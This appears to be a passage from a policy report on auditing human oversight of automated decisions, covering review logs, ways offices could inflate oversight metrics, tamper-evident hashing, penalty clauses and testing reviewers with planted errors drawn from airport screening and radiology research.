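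Existing technical standards only partly address nominal human sign-off. *Agentic process evidence* quotes a standard for AI systems from OWASP, a software security organisation. For security-critical actions that an AI initiates, the standard requires the log to include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. The log would contain all four even if the approver had read nothing before approving.

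*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* proposes also logging human involvement, including when authority passes between the software and a person, when oversight takes place and who is responsible for the final decision. It illustrates the idea with an invented hiring process, so it does not show how the scheme would work in a real office.

### The European Data Protection Supervisor's advice

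*TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), rejects the assumption that a decision is not automated as long as a human supervises it. Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the paper suggests presuming that the system makes the decisions and supervising it accordingly. It offers this as practical advice, not as an interpretation of the law.

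It cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed 95% of its recommendations. As in Poland, that figure alone could reflect either good software or poor review. A more informative experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre found that 1,400 professionals making hiring and lending decisions were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that was not. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Reviewers can therefore spend plenty of time on a case and still approve a discriminatory result.

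The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024). Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. A log can provide good evidence of the first two, but little evidence of whether a reviewer feared the consequences of disagreeing and almost none of the reviewer's intentions.

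In May 2026 the EDPS followed up with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. It includes a maximum workload per shift, a ban on other tasks during review, a record of every override, and measurements of reaction time. Auditors should also sample a set share of the logs, such as 10%, covering both favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

The checklist lets each EU institution choose its own workload limit, and the EDPS presents the checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of legal compliance. According to Simmons & Simmons, the EDPS has called for standard metrics because there is still no agreed measure of good oversight.

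### A log that shows who decided

Suppose a benefits office uses software that recommends approving or refusing each application. A useful log would record four steps:

1. The reviewer opens the case, and the log notes which files they read and for how long.
2. The reviewer enters a provisional judgement, which the system locks.
3. The system shows its recommendation and records which version of the software produced it.
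4. The reviewer enters a final decision and a reason.

In this example, the office lets reviewers skip the second step. Ten cases might look like this:

| Case | Software | Files opened | Active time | Provisional | Final | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | 4 of 4 | 410 s | Refuse | Refuse | Income above limit |
| 2 | Refuse | 0 of 3 | 4 s | None | Refuse | "Agree" |
| 3 | Approve | 3 of 3 | 290 s | Approve | Approve | Rent and income confirmed |
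| 4 | Refuse | 5 of 5 | 620 s | Approve | Approve | Software used an old payslip |
| 5 | Refuse | 0 of 2 | 6 s | None | Refuse | "Agree" |
| 6 | Approve | 0 of 2 | 3 s | None | Approve | "Agree" |
| 7 | Refuse | 3 of 4 | 350 s | Approve | Refuse | Undeclared savings |
| 8 | Refuse | 0 of 4 | 5 s | None | Refuse | "Agree" |
| 9 | Approve | 2 of 2 | 240 s | Approve | Approve | Eligible as a carer |
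| 10 | Refuse | 0 of 3 | 7 s | None | Refuse | "Agree" |

A regulator could count a decision as delegated if the reviewer opened no files and made no provisional judgement. By that test, five of the ten decisions (50%) were delegated, including four of the six refusals (67%). Without this test, the office could claim that humans made all ten decisions.

The median review time is halfway between the fifth and sixth shortest times:

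(7 + 240) / 2 = 123.5 seconds

Nobody spent close to two minutes on a case. The median is also unstable, because one more skimmed case would lower it to 7 seconds and one more careful review would raise it to 240 seconds. The regulator should calculate the median separately for the two groups, which gives 5 seconds for the delegated cases and 350 seconds for the others.

The overrule rate is 10%, since the reviewer changed the outcome only in case 4. It is 20% among the cases someone read and zero among the rest. Case 7 deserves a closer look because the reviewer first wanted to approve it. If the undeclared savings appear only in the file the reviewer never opened, the reason probably came from the software.

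### How an office could game the figures

The simplest way to inflate logged review times is to leave files open. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 cases in an eight-hour shift and the office wants the log to show five minutes for each. The office could log the required 1,000 minutes in a 480-minute shift by having the reviewer open several cases at once. If the system times only one case at a time, the average cannot exceed 2.4 minutes.

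A reviewer could sit in front of an unread file for five minutes, so a long time in the log is much weaker evidence than the four-second timestamp in Bock's debt case. But the employer would pay for those five minutes just as it would for a real review, so faking one saves money only if the reviewer does other work at the same time or a script imitates the activity. The EDPS's rule against combining review with other tasks would help prevent the first, if enforced.

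An office worried about a low overrule rate could set reviewers a quota, which they might meet by reversing unimportant cases. It could also raise the rate in a less obvious way, by making the software worse. If the office programs it to refuse 300 clearly eligible people out of 10,000, reviewers can restore them and report an overrule rate of 3% without looking harder at anyone else. Because the log includes the version number, an inspector can rerun the earlier version on the same applications and see where the new errors came from.

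The share delegated is vulnerable to splitting. Suppose software effectively decides 800 of 1,000 applications, or 80%. The office divides each application into five recorded decisions: identity, address, household size, completeness and entitlement. A clerk clicks to confirm the first four, and the software still decides entitlement in the same 800 cases:

800 / 5,000 = 16%

The regulator can prevent this by counting one outcome per application and comparing the total with the number of decision letters sent. Doing so is harder when several AI agents each handle part of a case. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the complete decision. Every log for a case would need to carry the same case number so that an inspector could combine them.

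### Tamper-evident records and outside data

An office could also edit the log afterwards. A common protection uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record and that changes if anyone alters the record. Each entry's hash can include the one before it:

hash of entry 2 = H(entry 2, hash of entry 1)

If the office sends the latest hash to the regulator every evening, the regulator can detect a change from "4 seconds" to "240 seconds" in an old entry, because every later hash would stop matching.

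*Traccia* (2026) describes a platform that hashes an AI system's inputs and outputs and links each decision to the person who approved it. It presents this link as a way to implement Article 14. That claim is too strong, because the link identifies the approver but does not show whether they considered the case. Hashes also cannot detect an entry that was false from the start.

Outside data can expose some false or missing log entries, if the office either does not control the data or created it for another purpose. If the software supplier billed for 10,000 recommendations and the log has 9,000 entries, 1,000 cases are missing. Payroll records show whether a reviewer was at work. Appeal results can show whether cases with long review times contain fewer mistakes, though the regulator would have to allow for differences in case difficulty and in who appeals.

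### The cost to reviewers' privacy

This log also records how long an employee looked at each document throughout the day. An employer could use it to rank staff or punish slow reviewers, and reviewers who know that might start pacing their work to the clock, as the smear readers did. The EDPS recommends responding to failures by examining the whole system rather than blaming the reviewer.

Using software to analyse the log may create further legal duties. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool that looks for unusual patterns in completed benefit decisions can qualify for the exemption from high-risk classification if it does not evaluate staff. A recruitment tool that also assesses the recruiters' personal characteristics cannot qualify, because this counts as profiling. A program that scores individual reviewers for rubber-stamping might therefore be high-risk itself.

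Offices can reduce the intrusion by logging reviewers under codes instead of names and giving the key to someone outside their line of management. The regulator would ask for a name only after finding suspicious figures. The log needs to record file openings and active time, but not webcam images or every keystroke. Codes protect staff less in a team of three, where colleagues can guess who "reviewer 2" is.

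It is harder to decide how long to keep the logs. Deleting them after six months protects reviewers, but someone who challenges a refusal in the seventh month may find the evidence gone. The Dutch fine on Uber came six years after the drivers' complaint. An office could keep each case record for as long as the applicant can contest the decision, and delete the detailed timings once it has calculated the total. That much monitoring seems justified for decisions that can take away someone's income or home.

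### Penalty clauses as another way to prove oversight

Bauer uses a formal model to consider a way to prove that oversight is real without watching reviewers. A company that sells AI-assisted work promises in its contract to pay the client if the work fails, so the penalty is contractual rather than a regulator's fine. A company with capable reviewers will have to pay less often, so it can afford to promise more than one that only pretends to have them. Clients can then use the size of the promise to distinguish between the two.

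Let v be the value of the job and L the promised payment. The clause works only if it meets three conditions:

- L is at least v / θ, where θ is the probability that the client can prove a failure.
- The company has enough capital or insurance to pay L.
- L is no more than m × v, where m is the multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

The probability θ falls if the reviewer and the AI rely on the same underlying model, because they are then more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose it would be 0.85 without this overlap and the overlap reduces it by 40%:

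θ = 0.85 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.51

L / v = 1 / 0.51 ≈ 1.96

The clause then has to promise almost twice the value of the job. If courts enforce only compensation for the actual loss, m is 1 and the clause cannot work.

English courts may enforce more than the loss if the clause protects a legitimate interest and is not out of all proportion to it. Bauer assumes that courts would recognise real oversight as such an interest, but only in cases where a clause could actually prove it. That depends on the multiple that companies expect courts to enforce, so expectations feed back into the law:

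next m = 1 + λ × F(m)

F(m) is the share of cases in which the current multiple is high enough, and λ is the most that courts would add to compensation. The model also assumes that companies set their clauses at the highest multiple courts might allow.

For England, Bauer sets λ at 3, based on a case in which courts upheld an interest rate four times the standard one. The expected multiple rises to 4 if it starts above 1.77 and falls to 1 if it starts below, and at 1 no clause can prove that oversight is real. American courts allow no addition, so the model's multiple for them is always 1.

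Losing insurance could trigger the fall. If English companies could pay only 1.5 times the value of a job, the expected multiple would drop below the threshold within three periods, and restoring the insurance afterwards would not reverse the drop. Losing cover for only one period would do no permanent damage.

Bauer verified the core of the mathematics in Lean, a proof-checking language, but the predictions depend on how courts behave. The threshold of 1.77 ranges from about 1.6 to 2.2 under other assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the capacity for human oversight as a legitimate interest.

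For delegation caps, the larger problem is that the client in the model wants real oversight, while an insurer or employer that saves money by skipping review has no reason to demand such a clause. The people it rejects are not parties to the contract. Even with the clause, the client needs records to prove the failure. In the example, if better logs raised the initial probability of proof from 0.85 to 0.95, the required promise would fall from 1.96 to 1.75 times the value of the job.

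## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A log can record that a reviewer opened every file in a case, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake. Airports test this directly, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tracks which security staff notice them.

### How airports plant weapons

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how the method works in cabin baggage screening:

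1. A screener, the officer who inspects the X-rays, logs in with a personal ID.
2. The software picks a small share of bags, usually 1% to 4%, and adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb at a random position.
3. If the screener suspects a weapon and presses a button, the screen shows whether it was a planted one. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again without it.
4. The software stores the result under the screener's ID.

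Airports in the EU can meet their security rules in other ways too, such as searching a set share of bags by hand. For airports that plant images, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets standards for the software. In the version in force in January 2020, the software must not warn screeners of a planted image, but must show them a message after they miss one. It must also keep individual results for at least 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date. Screeners who score below a threshold need extra training.

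The United States has a similar system. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by Congress's auditors, explains that local managers had to check scores every month and retrain anyone below a secret target. But in 2013 nearly 14% of airports sent headquarters no scores. Some had new X-ray machines that could not run the software, and headquarters had no process for noticing missing scores.

The EU also limits how long people may look at X-rays. Screeners should "normally" stop after 20 minutes and then review no images for at least ten, according to the rule that CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, quotes. In an eight-hour shift, that allows at most:

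480 minutes × 20/30 = 320 minutes of screening

Unlike the American rule for smear readers, this rule limits minutes rather than cases, so an airport can still speed up the belt. It suits checkpoints because screeners there can rotate to other jobs, such as searching bags. CASRA notes that breaks are harder to organise when screeners work remotely. An office where people review AI outputs all day would have the same difficulty.

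### What the scores measure

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the item in a covert test.

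Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. A screener who catches 90% of planted images will therefore probably catch fewer than 90% of real weapons. In earlier research at another airport, screeners considered about a third of planted images unrealistic, which may make those images easier to spot.

Average scores rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images.

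### Why people miss rare errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search simulated baggage images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews the explanations for why people miss rare targets: they become less willing to report one, decide sooner that nothing is there and look at fewer objects. In a screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

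Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), 14 radiologists at an American hospital agreed to have test cases slipped into their work. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without. Cancers still made up only about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 30% of the planted ones. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. The two settings differed in other ways, but the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

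This means reviewers of AI decisions are more likely to miss each remaining error as the software improves. Suppose they miss errors at the rates in the 2005 experiment. If the software makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 decisions, reviewers miss 160. If it makes only 100, they miss 30. The public is still better off, but reviewers now catch 70% of the errors instead of 84%.

Planted errors may help reviewers catch real ones by making errors less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with planted Ts to 250 ordinary trials raised the overall share to 25%, and students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. But further experiments showed that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones,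 so an office that planted only arithmetic mistakes might not help its reviewers spot a mistaken identity.

Planting errors may also not be the best way to improve reviewers' accuracy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not beat having two people read each mammogram. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that in an earlier experiment, bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. The main reason to plant errors is therefore to measure how well reviewers catch them.

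### What happens when the AI is wrong

Researchers have used the same idea to study automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The experiment predates today's medical AI, but better software does not make the result obsolete, because the experiment measured how readers respond to bad advice.

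Training does not seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written cases and advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in using AI. Half the doctors got advice with errors planted in three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others.

Extra time may not be enough either. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with and without AI advice. By their measure, wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. With 28 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence against workload limits.

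The Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending tested a different failure, in which the software itself discriminates. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others got recommendations from either a "fair" AI that ignored sex and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

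The participants often ignored both systems. Even when the AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI changed the results. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men.

People in this review often rejected the AI's advice, but not in the cases where it was discriminatory. An inspector who looked only at the overrule rate would have thought the review was excellent. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants were averse to algorithms, not subject to automation bias, and that they followed the generic AI more when it matched their own preferences. To test for discrimination, an inspector would have to plant pairs of applications that differ only in sex or nationality and compare the outcomes.

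### Approval rates for coding agents

AI coding agents, which write and run software, often ask the user's permission before changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. A month earlier, it had found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

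The 93% has the same weakness as the Polish job centres' overrule rate, because nobody knows how many of the requests deserved a refusal.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it worked, according to Anthropic. They may have replaced routine approval clicks with more selective supervision. A company could test either method by planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command, such as one that appears to delete a database, and counting how many users stop it.

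### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies and found two faults. First, people cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often make its results worse when they intervene. Second, the promise of human oversight reassures the public, which helps agencies adopt flawed algorithms and blame the employee who approved the decision when something goes wrong.

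Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate at all and present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether it may go ahead. Without good evidence that human oversight works, the agency could not use it to justify adopting the algorithm.

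One reply is that catching errors is only part of the reason to involve people. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), point out that a person may also be there to give reasons, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility. A claimant who has lost her income may want to speak to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But an official who spends four seconds on a case serves none of these purposes either.

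Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), thinks better institutions can reduce the problem of unreliable overseers, for example by having someone check the overseers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on software security, proposes giving people fewer things to approve. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions, auditing a sample catches more errors than asking a person to approve each one. The paper reports no experiment, and its proposal would not satisfy a law that requires a human decision in every case.

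Green's criticism is convincing where an agency has no evidence that its reviewers catch any errors. The agency could get that evidence by planting errors, but a trial before launch could be misleading. If half the test cases contain errors, reviewers will be unusually alert, like the radiologists in the laboratory who missed only 12% of cancers. The agency would need to repeat the test during normal work, where errors are rare.

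### A test for a benefits office

An office might have 20 reviewers who together handle 10,000 applications in a few weeks. A tester adds 200 cases in which the software's recommendation is wrong and the file contains enough information to show it. For example, the software might have used an old payslip or confused two people with the same name. About 2% of the cases the reviewers see are then planted.

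They catch 120 of the 200, a catch rate of 60%. The usual formula gives the margin of error at 95% confidence:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

The true rate for errors of this kind is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. This range assumes that the 200 results are independent, but each reviewer saw ten of the planted cases, and some reviewers are better than others. If results from the same reviewer have a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error grows from about 7 to about 9 percentage points.

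The total can hide a serious problem:

| Planted error | Cases | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly approves | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Software wrongly refuses | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 60% |

These reviewers are twice as good at catching overpayments as wrongful refusals. They may have learned that managers complain about overpayments but never about refusals.

The tester should also plant cases in which the software is right. Without them, the test could not identify a reviewer who overruled every recommendation, because that reviewer would catch all 200 errors.

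The catch rate makes the overrule rate much more useful. Suppose reviewers correctly changed 300 of the 10,000 real recommendations. If they catch 60% of real errors too, the software made about 500:

300 / 0.6 = 500

About 200 people then got a wrong decision despite the review. The range of 53% to 67% gives a figure of roughly 150 to 265.

This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Ghanem suggests checking this by dividing the reviewers' miss rate on the software's own errors by their miss rate on planted errors. If an independent recheck shows that they miss 60% of the real errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, so the test is too easy. The recheck can miss errors too, as the rescreening of smears did.

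Ten planted cases are far too few to judge one reviewer. If the reviewer caught six, the margin of error on that 60% score would be about 30 percentage points. At the airport, screeners needed an average of 214 planted images each before their scores were reliable enough to justify consequences such as retraining. A reviewer who handles 70 cases a day, 2% of them planted, would take about 150 working days to see that many. An office should therefore use the results to judge its own procedures first.

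The test is cheap compared with the review itself. Reviewing 200 planted errors and 200 correct cases at six minutes each would take 40 hours of staff time. Writing all 400 might take half an hour each, or another 200 hours. At €30 an hour, the test would cost €7,200.

### Who should plant the errors

An office that writes its own test has a reason to make it easy. It might also warn reviewers, or tell them afterwards what to look for. American airports had this problem with covert tests, in which people carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. GAO reports that local staff ran the tests until 2015, when headquarters sent a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, partly because small airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise. The gap narrowed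 after headquarters discussed the results with local managers.

An outside tester should therefore choose the cases, and the results should go automatically to the regulator. Britain already centralises part of this for airports. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the fictional images approved for use on screening equipment there. A benefits regulator could keep a similar library, but would have to add new files whenever the rules or the software changed.

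### Protecting real applicants

The safest way to plant an error is to invent the applicant. Evans and colleagues gave their test mammograms fictitious names and ID numbers, and kept the results out of the hospital's official records. A benefits office would likewise have to stop its system from sending letters or payments to these invented applicants. It would also need to exclude the planted cases from its statistics, and add enough staff time that real applicants do not wait longer.

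The alternative is to change the software's recommendation on a real application, much as airports add a weapon to a real bag. This looks more authentic but is riskier. If a reviewer approves a planted refusal, the office has to intercept it before it takes effect, then show the reviewer the true recommendation and have them decide again. If the interception failed even briefly, someone could be left without money for rent, so invented applicants are better for testing benefits decisions, and probably credit decisions too.

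### How reviewers could learn to spot the tests

Invented applicants may be recognizable because they have no earlier correspondence, or no entry in another government database. A reviewer who knows this can search for the name first and read carefully only if nothing comes up. Those searches would appear in the log, and the tester can make them useless by creating matching records.

Reviewers may also recognise a file they have seen before, or hear about it from a colleague. EU rules require airports that plant images of entire bags to have a collection large enough that a screener is unlikely to see the same image twice within 12 months. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images every year. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases confidential and rotating them.

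A tester can measure how much reviewers have learned about the planted errors by comparing how often they catch old ones and new ones of similar difficulty. If reviewers catch 90% of the old errors and 60% of the new ones, they have probably learned to recognize the old ones. Delaying feedback would also slow this learning. In the letter-search experiments, the benefit of planted targets seemed to come from making targets feel more common, not from feedback alone, so an office might lose little of that benefit by telling reviewers their results only once a month.

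A reviewer could cheat without lowering their catch rate by pasting every file into a second AI system and overruling the first whenever the two disagree. The catch rate might be excellent, which is good for applicants, but no person would have considered the cases. Enforcing a delegation cap meant to keep people in control would still require logs or interviews.

### Whether any regulator requires it

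No regulator appears to require planted errors for AI decisions about people. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act mentions them. The closest rule is the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, since the share of planted errors they catch would be good evidence of whether they do. But a provider could also try to meet that requirement with an on-screen warning or a training course.

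Respondents to the Dutch consultation proposed control questions with a similar purpose, so the idea has some support. An organisation could also run the tests voluntarily. A measured catch rate would have been far more persuasive in the Amsterdam appeal court than Uber's description of its team. But a company that expects a poor result has a reason not to run the tests, because they would create a record that a court or regulator could demand.
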